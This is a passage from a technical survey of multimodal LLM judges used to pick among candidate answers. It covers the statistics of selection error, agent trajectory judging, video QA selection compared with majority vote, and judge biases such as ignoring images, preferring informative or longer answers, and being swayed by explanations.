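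Quality supplies 1/(1 + v) of the variance in the scores. With normal distributions, it also supplies that share of any given score on average, so a candidate with score s has an expected quality of s/(1 + v) and an expected error of sv/(1 + v). Putting in the winner's expected score gives

expected quality of the pick = m_N / sqrt(1 + v)

expected error of the pick = v × m_N / sqrt(1 + v).

The judge's errors average zero over all candidates, but the winner's expected error is positive, because a candidate is more likely to win if the judge has overrated it. With v = 1, errors vary as much as quality does:

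| N | Quality of a perfect judge's pick (m_N) | Score of the pick | Quality of the pick | Error in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Going from 4 to 16 candidates raises expected quality by 0.52. But the winning score rises by 1.04, so a developer who tracked progress by the judge's scores would see twice the real improvement. With any number of candidates, the judge achieves 71% of the gain that a perfect judge would, and it needs nine candidates to match a perfect judge's pick from four.

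The formula applies to candidates for a single task, so only differences within that task matter. A judge can score well overall by telling easy tasks from hard ones, but this doesn't help it choose among answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), which concerns text-only judges, gives an example with four answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge ties all four, the system picks at random and gets an average quality of about 0.74, however well the judge's scores track quality across the whole dataset.

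### Rare large errors and shared errors

With normal errors, more candidates always help, but with heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, they can hurt. Suppose a judge scores 99% of candidates perfectly but gives the other 1% a huge score unrelated to their quality. The pick is then good only if the set contains none of those misscored candidates, so its expected quality is 0.99^N × m_N, where m_N is the expected quality of the best of N candidates. That is 0.99 with 4 candidates, 1.50 with 16 and 0.92 with 100. Beyond a certain point, adding candidates lowers the expected quality of the pick, because the growing risk of including a misscored candidate outweighs the chance of finding a better one.

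An error that raises every candidate's score equally does not affect the ranking. If half the error variance in the table were of this kind, the effective v would be 0.5 and the pick from 16 candidates would have an expected quality of 1.44 instead of 1.25. But similar candidates often share an error that the others do not, which can make the pick worse. If 16 attempts contain only four distinct answers, and copies of an answer share both its quality and the judge's error, the judge is effectively choosing among four candidates and the expected quality is 0.73.

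*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses judges that only accept or reject each candidate. Suppose that 30% of candidates are correct, and that the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 24 correct and 21 wrong ones on average, so an accepted candidate is correct 53% of the time. A system that returns a random accepted candidate succeeds 48% of the time with four candidates and 53% with 16, even though at least one of the 16 is correct 99.7% of the time. Adding more candidates can't raise the success rate above 53%.

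Asking the judge again may not help, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again, and other judges tend to accept it too. If a judge accepts a wrong answer on 70% of calls, a majority vote over three independent calls accepts it 78% of the time.

### Choosing among attempts at a computer task

Behavior Judge, the system that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built for computer-use agents, has one judge compare written narratives of what each attempt changed on screen and pick the best. To write a narrative, a model compares screenshots from before and after each action. The system takes the second screenshot three seconds after the action so that slow pages have time to load. For clicks and drags, software marks the pointer's position on the first screenshot and adds an enlarged crop of the area around its final position. The crop helps the model notice, for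 example, that a click on "Save" had no effect even though the agent assumed it had worked.

The instruction in the judge's prompt to cite specific statements from the narratives raised the success rate by about one point in each of two tests.

The researchers compared Behavior Judge, which makes this joint choice, with WebJudge, an existing system they adapted to score each attempt separately from 1 to 5. An agent running on GPT-5 Mini made ten attempts at each of 361 OSWorld tasks and succeeded in 49.8% of attempts on average. Picking the attempt that WebJudge scored highest gave a success rate of 50.4%, while using Behavior Judge's picks gave 60.2%. WebJudge's results improved slightly up to about four attempts per task, levelled off, and then fell at around ten.

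Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that selection keeps improving only if the judge compares attempts with one another. The gap between their judge and WebJudge is large enough to support joint judging here, but WebJudge is a different system, not the same judge reading one narrative at a time. WebJudge also broke ties at random, and a five-point scale produces many ties among ten attempts.

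The researchers also varied the number of attempts, using GPT-5 as the agent. Its attempts succeeded 62.6% of the time on average. They compared choosing among all the attempts at once with a chain of pairwise comparisons, in which the winner of each comparison is compared with the next attempt.

| Method | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint choice | 64.7% | 66.1% | 68.0% | 66.9% |
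| Chain of pairwise comparisons | 62.8% | 63.6% | 63.7% | 66.0% |

The joint choice reached 69.9% with ten attempts. The dip between four and five attempts is about four tasks and is probably chance, since the rate was 66.5% with four GPT-5 attempts in another experiment in the paper. The success rate rises overall, but most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. On smaller tests with three attempts per task, it rose from 50.2% to 56.6% on Windows and from 68.1% to 71.6% on Android.

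These comparisons give every attempt the same number of steps. When the researchers instead fixed the total number of steps and divided it among the attempts, a single attempt did best when that total was small, because attempts that shared the steps ran out before finishing.

Using several agent models raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, but the judge does not always pick a successful one. Each row below covers four attempts per task, split equally among the models listed.

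| Source of the attempts | At least one succeeds | The judge's pick succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.7% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 | 80.5% | 68.4% |

The four-model mix most often includes a successful attempt for the judge to pick, but its result is worse than Claude Opus 4.5's alone. The mix includes GPT-5 Mini, the weakest of the four, so the judge probably has more failed attempts to reject.

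A stronger judge can raise success more than better descriptions do. The open model Qwen3-VL-30B succeeded in 33.3% of its attempts on average. With ten attempts to choose from, using Qwen both to describe and to judge them raised success to 40.9%. Using GPT-5 only for the descriptions gave 44.7%, using it only as the judge gave 49.4%, and using it for both gave 51.5%.

### Picking answers to questions about video

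For questions with a definite answer, a system can skip the judge and take the most common answer. This majority vote takes almost no extra compute once the candidates exist, so a judge is useful only if it is more accurate.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests this on Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 six-option questions about videos. The model Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times. A second model was then given frames from the video and the eight answers, and picked one.

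| Method, with N = 8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the eight | 55.6% |
| Majority vote | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge | 62.0% |
| At least one of the eight is right | 78.8% |

With 16 answers, at least one was right on 82.5% of questions, but majority-vote accuracy stayed at 59.0%. The extra answers mostly repeated the same mistakes, which voting cannot correct. A judge can overrule a wrong majority, but even GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 17 points below the 82.5% maximum. Weak judges did worse than the vote, and Phi-3.5-Vision, the weakest on this test, scored 51.8%.

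A judge that watches the video can also answer the question itself, so it can beat the vote without being good at selecting. When the researchers withheld the candidates, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.1% on Video-Holmes, so seeing them added 7.9 points. On TempCompass, another video test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 87.2% as a judge, against 79.2% for the vote. But it scored about one point higher without the candidates, so generating them wasted computation.

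The standard scoring also credits the judge for a right answer that none of the candidates gave. With stricter scoring and a correction for multiple tests, the judge's lead over the vote on Video-Holmes was no longer statistically significant.

The vote is hardest to beat when it is already very accurate. On VRBench, where the vote reached about 91%, Muse Spark scored 3.3 points below it and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.6 points below. MLVU-Test is an exception, because neither judge clearly beat the vote there even though it reached only about 73%.

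Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, trained two reward models for video. VideoDRM scores each answer separately, while VideoGRM writes a comparison of two answers. The researchers tested both on Video-Holmes with eight candidates per question, excluding questions on which the candidates were all right or all wrong. Accuracy was 44.7% without selection, 54.8% with VideoGRM and 63.5% with VideoDRM, and both models beat the majority vote. The gain over all questions would be smaller, because selection cannot change the result on the excluded ones.

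On a second benchmark, VideoMME, accuracy generally rose with N, but VideoDRM's fell slightly between four and six candidates. Accuracy also fell between six and eight when the same model answered and judged. At eight candidates, both reward models beat the vote only modestly. Their training data included preference pairs made from Video-Holmes training questions, which may be why they did so much better on that benchmark.

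### Why benchmark accuracy may not predict the gain

Developers often choose a judge by its accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs. Li, Fan and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that this accuracy did not predict how much their scorers improved best-of-N selection.

The researchers trained each scorer, a small layer on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL model, to score an image caption above a copy with an altered detail, such as a blue fence instead of a red one. They then had Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 8 billion parameters write 16 answers to each of 500 hard questions about photographs, and compared several ways of choosing one answer.

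| Way of choosing among 16 answers | Answers from the 2B model | Answers from the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Scorer built on the 2B model | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| Scorer built on the 8B model | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Probability that the untrained 2B model gives the answer | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| At least one answer is right | 94.0% | 88.4% |

The 2B scorer chose better among the 8B model's answers than the 8B scorer did, even though the 8B scorer is better on the benchmark categories the researchers use to compare scorers. On the same answers, the untrained model's probabilities did slightly better than the 8B scorer and nearly as well as the 2B scorer.

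Li and colleagues argue that the gain depends mainly on whether the most common answer in the set is trustworthy. The 8B model often repeated the same wrong answer. Its most common answer made up 85% of the set on average but was wrong on about a third of the questions. In that case, every scorer beat the vote by at least 7 points. On MathVista and MMMU, two tests where agreement among the answers was a good sign of correctness, the vote beat the trained scorer by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

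This explains when a scorer should replace the vote, but not why the two scorers swapped places. The differences between them are only 2.0 and 3.6 points, from one training run per scorer, and may be partly due to chance. The result may also be specific to this kind of scorer. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study of judges that write out their verdicts, in which accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated above 0.9 with best-of-N accuracy on MMMU-Pro.

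Another likely reason for the mismatch is that the errors in benchmark pairs differ from those in the outputs a judge is used to compare. Li and colleagues retrained a scorer on correct and incorrect outputs from the generators themselves. When it selected one of 16 captions, its selections mentioned an object missing from the image 5.1 percentage points less often than the generator's default captions did. Scorers trained on altered captions had not produced this improvement. Yet the retrained scorer's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The same automatic check for missing objects labelled the training captions and measured the result, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of caption error.

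In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) measured how much worse results are when a judge is chosen with the wrong test. In one test, models had to reject a false claim that an event never happened in a video. In the other, they had to reject a claim that described a real event with a wrong detail. InternVL3.5-38B did best on the first test and Qwen3-VL-32B on the second. Both models then scored five candidate answers to each of 400 video questions.

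| Answer used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer, without selection | 44.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B's top choice | 47.8% to 48.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B's top choice | 53.3% to 53.5% |
| Any of the five is right | 72.3% to 72.5% |

The ranges reflect a few answers whose correctness was unknown. The judge from the first test recovered about half as much accuracy as the judge from the second. When people labelled 100 of the answering model's mistakes, 73 were wrong details and 3 were denials that the event happened, so the second test was much closer to the actual task.

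Tests on pairs can also overstate a judge's accuracy with more candidates. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested text-only judges on the work of research agents. Their accuracy fell when they had to pick out a verified reference from among four to seven flawed alternatives instead of comparing it with one. Some of this drop is unavoidable because the chance level falls from 50% to between 12.5% and 20%. The drop was largest when the judge had to follow the agents' whole working process, which meant comparing several long records.

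### Fitting many images into one prompt

A joint judge's input grows slowly with N when the candidates are short answers about the same video, but much faster when each candidate has its own images. Ten attempts with 50 screenshots each, at 1,000 tokens per screenshot, would take 500,000 tokens. To fit them into 100,000, a developer could keep ten screenshots per attempt, shrink every screenshot to a fifth of its tokens, or replace the images with text, but each option can remove the detail that distinguishes a successful attempt from a failed one.

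Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared several of these options using ten GPT-5 Mini attempts per task. Their screenshot-only version could include only 50 images in total, or five per attempt, even though an attempt could last 100 steps.

| What the judge read about each attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Five evenly spaced screenshots | 56.0% |
| A summary of three to six sentences | 55.0% |
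| A separate caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
| A narrative of what each action changed | 60.2% |

All four beat the average attempt's 49.8%. The narratives probably work best because they record the effect of every action, which a caption of a single screenshot can't show and a short summary may leave out.

A judge that reads narratives depends on what the describing model noticed. Human reviewers confirmed that 12 of Behavior Judge's apparent errors were real, and eight of those came from false statements in the narratives. In one, the task was to make a photo's colours more vivid, and the describing model missed a small minus sign and reported a setting of -17 as 17. Enlarging the image helped little with such fine text.

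The other four mistakes involved attempts that used code. Code can finish a task in one step, which leaves a very short narrative, while clicking through menus produces a long and plausible one. In one task, an agent hid the correct spreadsheet rows with code and stopped. In another attempt at it, the agent didn't notice that its code had worked and redid the task by hand. The judge chose the second attempt, which was wrong.

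Giving the judge the full text of every candidate avoids losing information in summaries but requires a long input. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) gave a judge the complete reasoning behind up to 29 solutions to each visual puzzle, which took 30,000 to 80,000 tokens. Some solvers had worked from images, but the judge read only text. With two guesses per puzzle, this method solved seven more of the 167 test puzzles than guessing the two most common answers. On one puzzle, the judge found the only correct solution even though 12 solutions agreed on one wrong answer and 8 on another. On 17 other puzzles, it missed a correct solution among the candidates, often because it chose the majority's wrong answer.

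Video judges also lose detail because they can take only a limited number of frames. In tests by Wei, Yao and colleagues, GPT-5.2 could take only 16 frames per video, or about one every four minutes for an hour-long video. The open models with the largest allowance got at most 240 frames, or one every 15 seconds, so even they could easily miss a brief event. But *Selecting or Solving?* compared smaller and larger allowances for the same judges six times, and the larger one never improved their choices.

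## Whether the verdict rests on the image, the criterion or appearance

A judge can agree with people for the wrong reasons. If the best answer in a benchmark is usually also the most detailed, a judge that ignores the image and picks the most detailed answer will score well. To find out what a verdict depends on, researchers change one input, keep the rest the same, and check whether the verdict changes.

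Researchers can test a judge with changes that should alter its verdict and changes that should not. Suppose a judge sees a photo of a red bicycle and gives the answer "The bicycle is red" 9 out of 10. If a researcher swaps the photo for one of a blue bicycle, the score should fall. If the researcher only saves the photo in another file format, the score should stay at 9. Both tests are needed, because a judge that scores at random will often pass the first, and one that gives every answer a 9 will always pass the second.

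### Taking the image away

Six multimodal judges scored between 45.6% and 70.9% on the VisionQ questions when shown the real image crops. When Vu and colleagues replaced the crops with blank tiles, and then with crops from a different question, accuracy fell to between 26.9% and 33.0%, about what guessing would give (32.2%), so the judges had been using the images. Yet four of the six always chose an answer when shown blank tiles, and the other two declined on at most 8.7% of questions. A system whose images failed to load would therefore still receive verdicts on nearly all questions.

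Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, found that many judges hardly change their scores when the image is removed. They had 26 multimodal models score written answers to questions about images, one answer at a time, on a scale from 1 to 10. They then altered the question, the image or both, and had the models score the same answers again. The benchmark has 1,804 examples, with questions written so that judging an answer requires the image.

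It covers nine kinds of alteration, which the researchers call bias types. Five damage the evidence, so the score should fall. For these, the measure is

BD = average of max(y - ŷ, 0) / (y - 1),

where y is the original score and ŷ the score after the alteration. A fall from 9 to 5 gives 4/8, or 0.5, and a fall to the lowest score gives 1. The other four alterations leave the quality of the answer unchanged, so the score should stay the same. For these, the measure is

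BC = average of 1 - |y - ŷ| / max(y - 1, 10 - y).

The denominator is the largest possible change from y, so a move from 9 to 7 gives 1 - 2/8, or 0.75. A sound judge scores close to 1 on both measures. The three named models in the table all used extended reasoning.

| Alteration | Measure | Average of all models | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image blacked out | BD | 0.287 | 0.192 | 0.680 | 0.912 |
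| Question removed | BD | 0.317 | 0.211 | 0.589 | 0.278 |
| Image and question both removed | BD | 0.547 | 0.200 | 0.917 | 0.988 |
| Unrelated question | BD | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| Unrelated image | BD | 0.516 | 0.296 | 0.959 | 0.955 |
| Description of the image added to the question | BC | 0.856 | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.936 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | BC | 0.905 | 0.961 | 0.925 | 0.947 |
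| Image altered without changing its content | BC | 0.835 | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.889 |
| Redundant text added to the image | BC | 0.874 | 0.908 | 0.903 | 0.933 |

The judges nearly always detected an answer to the wrong question, which they could do from the text alone, but were much worse at detecting an answer that didn't fit the image. GPT-5.1 barely lowered its scores even when it had neither the image nor the question. Gemini 3 Pro reacted strongly to a missing image but weakly to a missing question, perhaps because it could infer the question from the other two inputs. Larger models did not always do better, as the 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Critic had a lower overall average than the 7-billion one.

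BD counts only falls, so random variation between two scorings gives a positive value even for a judge that ignores the alteration. The low values in the table therefore, if anything, overstate how much the judges respond to the alteration.

Requiring a number can make judges look worse than they are, because declining to score an answer about a black image is the right response. When three judges could answer "N/A", GPT-5 mini did so on 17.2% of examples, Qwen3-VL-8B on 26.1% and LLaVA-Critic-7B on 6.5%. The researchers excluded those examples and found similar overall results on the rest, but the exclusion leaves out some cases of good judgment.

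### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The results of VisionQ and MM-JudgeBias differ mainly because they use different kinds of candidates. In VisionQ, the candidates are images and the question usually contains no hint about which is best, so a judge without the images can only guess. In MM-JudgeBias, the candidate is a written answer, and a judge can still reward it for being fluent, detailed and plausible when the image is missing.

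The required output also differs. A VisionQ judge must name a letter and can express doubt only by refusing, while an MM-JudgeBias judge can lower its score to show that the evidence is missing. The same model could therefore compare two pictures by looking at them and also give 8 out of 10 to a well-written description of a black rectangle. Ignoring the image is a bigger danger when the candidates are texts about an image than when they are images.

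More explicit prompts helped some judges. Lee and colleagues asked three judges to break the task into criteria and inspect each input separately before scoring. The average over all nine measures rose from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only from 0.647 to 0.653 for LLaVA-Critic-7B. A simpler instruction to check every input lowered LLaVA-Critic's average to 0.600.

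### Edits that the judge does not notice

If a verdict stays the same after a small edit to the image, the judge may have ignored the image, or it may have used the image but failed to detect the edit. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) combines two tests to tell these cases apart.

Suppose a chart shows a bar at 40, but the reasoning being judged gives its value as 50. The first test raises the bar to 50, which makes the reasoning correct, so the judge's verdict should change. The grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after such edits minus the share that change after harmless edits to the image.

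The second test keeps the chart the same and changes a value in the reasoning. The judge scores one version that says 40 and another that says 50, and the detection score is how often it rates the correct version higher. A judge that cannot see the chart would do this at most half the time, as long as the false value sounds as plausible as the true one.

The researchers ran both tests on nine multimodal judges and four datasets, and the grounding score exceeded the detection score in only one of the 36 combinations. GPT-4o averaged 0.43 for grounding and 0.65 for detection, while Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.70 and 0.87. The gap was largest for Llama-3.2-Vision on science questions, where it scored zero for grounding and 1.00 for detection, though on only 22 examples. An auditor who used only the grounding test would have rejected the model for ignoring images that it could read.

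This explanation does not cover every judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.50 for detection, which is not clear evidence that it used the image. The explanation also fits small edits much better than the large changes in MM-JudgeBias, because a judge that looks at a black or unrelated image should easily notice the difference.

### Preferring the more informative answer

Judges that neglect the image seem to rely largely on how much information an answer contains. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested six multimodal judges on pairs of written answers, with and without the image. On Chen and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, GPT-4o matched the human preference on 66.5% of pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. Across two benchmarks, the largest gain for any judge from adding the image was about four points.

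The image may change many individual verdicts even when accuracy rises only slightly, because new errors can cancel out new successes. The researchers therefore looked at which pairs the judges got wrong. They had GPT-4o label, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning it added more explanation, context or detail. They then compared the judges' accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer with their accuracy on pairs where people preferred the other one.

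GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the pairs in which people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of those in which they preferred the less informative one. The second group made up 32% of pairs, so a program that always picked the more informative answer would be right 68% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o. On data rebalanced to make the two groups equally large, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

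In one example, the question was about the name of a park. The first answer correctly stated that the name wasn't visible. The second gave an invented name and claimed that it appeared on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model, when asked directly, answered that the image did not show the name.

Zou and colleagues treat the second group as cases where correctness decided the human choice. But some people may have preferred a shorter or clearer answer, so some errors in that group may not be failures to check the image. The image helped more in that group than in the first, however, which fits Zou and colleagues' explanation.

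Their remedy, called BIRCH, has the judge check both answers against the image and remove or fix unsupported claims. The judge then merges the corrected answers into one reference text and compares the original answers with it. The researchers also tried a simpler version in which the judge wrote its own answer first and used that as the reference.

| GPT-4o's method | All pairs | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer |
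|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

Relying on its own answer made the judge too strict, because it penalised correct details missing from that answer. BIRCH avoids this by starting from the candidates' claims. It raised accuracy for all eight judges on both benchmarks, by up to 9.8 points, and the stronger models gained most. It also roughly doubled the time per comparison in a test with one open model. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was wrong on more than half the pairs in which people preferred the less informative answer. Zou and colleagues tested only pairs. With more candidates, the judge would have more claims to check and merge before it could compare the answers.

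### Recognising a visual error but not penalising it

The park example suggests that a judge can read an image correctly and still reward an answer that contradicts it. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* measures how often this happens. The researchers took correct answers and changed a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, but left the reasoning intact. They then checked whether the judge rated the correct version higher, and separately asked the judge about the image.

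Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct version in 30.5% of cases. In 14.0% of all cases it also answered the direct question wrongly, so it had probably misread the image. In the other 16.4% it answered the question correctly but still misjudged the pair. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained to judge, these two rates were 9.4% and 14.1%. Better vision would therefore reduce these mistakes but not eliminate them. Both judges did better when the researchers had damaged the reasoning as well as the visual detail, because they could then spot the bad answer from its text.

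New judges were trained on about 3,000 sets of three answers: a correct one, one with a false visual detail, and one with both a false detail and faulty reasoning. The judge ranked all three, and its reward depended on how close its ranking was to that order. This training cut Flex-Judge's error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%, with the largest reduction in cases where the model had already read the image correctly.

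Training also brought the judges closer to the human verdicts in the 2024 benchmark. For a judge built on Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy on pairs without ties rose from 66.3% to 69.1%, and average edit distance from the human batch rankings fell from 0.498 to 0.444. This small model was still further from the human rankings than GPT-4V, which had reached 0.361 on the same benchmark in 2024.

### Explanations that make a wrong answer convincing

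An answer often comes with an explanation, which gives the judge more text to weigh against the image. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the explanation while keeping the image, question and answer fixed. Fourteen multimodal judges accepted or rejected 180 answers, of which 96 were wrong.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
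|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification misled the judges into accepting wrong answers as much as an argument written to persuade did. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also accepted more right answers.

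Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers from its general readiness to accept. It uses z, which converts a rate into a position on the normal curve:

d' = z(wrong answers rejected) - z(right answers rejected)

c = [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)] / 2.

A higher d' means better discrimination, and a lower c means that the judge accepts more readily. Calculated from the average rates, d' rises from 0.54 with no explanation to 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning, while c falls from -0.46 to -0.88. The judges became much more lenient but no worse at telling the answers apart, and the researchers reached the same conclusion from the judges' individual results.

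The content of the explanation mattered, since generic filler made the judges slightly stricter and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Explanations affected open models the most, lowering their rejection of wrong answers by about 20 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected slightly more wrong answers when explanations were present. Warning the judge to be cautious, or having it solve the question first, helped only some models.

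This leniency is most harmful when a judge accepts or rejects one answer at a time. In an N-way comparison where every candidate has an explanation, equal leniency need not change the ranking. The risk is greater when only some candidates have explanations, because a wrong answer with an explanation may then rank above a right answer without one. Cai and colleagues did not test that case.

### Screen recordings in a browser study

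More visual evidence can also make a judge agree with people less often. In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), people submitted tasks for web-browsing agents, compared two agents' attempts and voted for the better one or a tie. GPT-4o then judged 25 of these comparisons from a text record of each agent's steps, an animated recording of its screen, or both.

The model matched the original vote 79% of the time with text alone, 68% with text and recordings, and 48% with recordings alone, although its stated confidence was higher with only the recordings. The drop from 79% to 68% is about three comparisons, so chance could explain it. The original votes are also noisy. The majority of a new group of people matched them only 63.2% of the time, mostly because of disagreements about ties. The poor result from recordings alone is the more reliable finding, and it is consistent with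 the advantage of written narratives over screenshots for desktop agents.

### Removing the criterion

A judge that uses the images may still ignore the criterion. Vu and colleagues tested this by replacing each VisionQ criterion with "Which output is better overall?" The six judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy.

Counting only the margin over guessing gives a somewhat different picture.

| Judge | With the criterion | Without it | Share of the margin over guessing that remains |
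|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 45.6% | 39.5% | 54% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.7% | 52.1% | 93% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 51.8% | 82% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 58.6% | 55.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 61.2% | 52.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 63.8% | 82% |

The criterion seems to matter for some judges, and the losses for Gemma-4-E4B, GPT-5.3-codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro are larger than chance would easily explain. Still, a general preference for the better-looking output accounts for most of what these judges get right.

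### Why one winner per question is not enough

The small loss doesn't prove that the judges ignored the criterion. Suppose output A is sharper, smoother and more complete than output B. A judge that follows the criterion will choose A whether the question names sharpness or smoothness, and so will a judge that always picks the output it likes best. The two differ only when the criteria have different winners:

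| Question | Right answer | Judge that follows the criterion | Judge that picks its overall favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is sharper? | A | A | A |
| Which has the more accurate shape? | B | B | A |

Vu and colleagues say that a test of what the verdict rests on would need two criteria that favour different outputs from the same comparison. VisionQ has no such paired questions. Each comparison has one claimed winner, and authors tend to publish figures in which their own method looks better overall.

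The criterion was swapped for a different one on the larger VisionQ question set, using three small Gemma models. For Gemma-4-E4B, the swap changed about 27% of answers, while rewording the original question changed 15%, so the criterion had some influence. But accuracy was lower when the question named the right criterion (49.1%) than when it asked only which output was better overall (53.2%). The version trained on every candidate order changed only 16% to 21% of its answers after a swap. Training made it rely more on the images but did not teach it to follow the criterion.

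### Giving the judge a reference image

Adding the missing reference image, such as the original of an edited photo, helped the two larger Gemma models as well as GPT-5.3-codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemma models' accuracy rose by 8.3 and 9.3 points on questions that had a reference image. MiMo v2.5 gained 5.9 points, which could be chance.

The smallest judge, Gemma-4-E4B, lost 8.8 points, perhaps because the extra images made the comparison harder for it. The extra images caused these changes, not the fuller wording that came with them, since the wording alone never changed accuracy by more than 2.6 points.

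In one question, the judges had to choose the method that reconstructed the geometry of a 3D scene most accurately. Two of the six judges chose the same method as the authors when they weren't shown the input photograph, and all six did when they were. Across the benchmark, though, the judges did worse on fidelity to a reference than on the form of objects, even when they could see the reference. GPT-5.3-codex scored 56% on fidelity and 72% on form.

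### Human labels for each criterion

Unlike VisionQ, *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) has conflicting criteria, although its candidates are written answers about images. People compared 425 pairs of answers on one criterion at a time, such as completeness, clarity or freedom from invented details. In 315 of the pairs, at least two criteria had different winners. For example, one answer might describe more of the image while the other contained fewer errors. The researchers then asked 25 multimodal judges for a separate verdict on each criterion.

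They report how often a judge gets every criterion right for a pair, how often it gets both sides of a conflict right, and how often it gives different verdicts on any two criteria that conflict.

| Judge and type of task | Average per criterion | Every criterion right | Both sides of a conflict right | Verdicts differ where criteria conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, open-ended | 69.7% | 32.8% | 43.1% | 64.6% |
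| GPT-5, open-ended | 68.5% | 29.8% | 38.5% | 62.6% |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 80.9% | 53.2% | 65.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 77.4% | 45.2% | 56.6% | 78.9% |

o4-mini had the study's highest rate of getting every criterion right, at 32.8% on open-ended tasks and 53.2% on reasoning tasks. These rates understate how well it judges individual criteria, because each pair has between three and four on average. A judge that was right 69.7% of the time on each criterion, with independent errors, would get them all right on about 30% of pairs.

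A judge that flipped a coin for each of three criteria would give at least two different verdicts 75% of the time. On open-ended tasks, o4-mini and GPT-5 did so less often (last column), even though the correct verdicts always differed. They seem to form an overall preference and repeat it for several criteria, as the VisionQ results also suggest.

Judges trained on overall preferences can be much worse at changing their verdict when the criterion changes. On open-ended pairs where the criteria conflicted, UnifiedReward-7B gave different verdicts for different criteria only 16.5% of the time, compared with 36.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from. This training did improve verdicts about how well an answer used the image, at least for judges built on Qwen. Taking a majority vote over several o4-mini runs raised its share of fully correct pairs on open-ended tasks from 32.8% to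 37.1%, but repetition did not reliably help most other judges.

The pairs are harder than usual because Xiong and colleagues discarded those on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality. They also kept only criteria on which the human raters agreed, apart from an occasional tie. The results therefore show how judges perform when answers involve trade-offs, and judges should do better when one answer is superior in every respect.

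### Length

Longer answers usually contain more information, so a preference for one can look like a preference for the other. Zou and colleagues measured length bias the same way as informativeness bias, by comparing accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer with accuracy on the rest. For GPT-4o, the gap was 32.9 points for length and 59.0 for informativeness. When they kept only pairs whose answers were similar in length, the informativeness gap fell to 44.6 points. Length therefore accounts for part of the preference for informative answers, but most of that preference would remain if every answer were trimmed to the same length.

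Lee and colleagues tested length more directly by pairing an answer with a wordier version that had the same meaning. Five multimodal judges tended to favour the wordier version, and this bias was generally stronger than their position bias.

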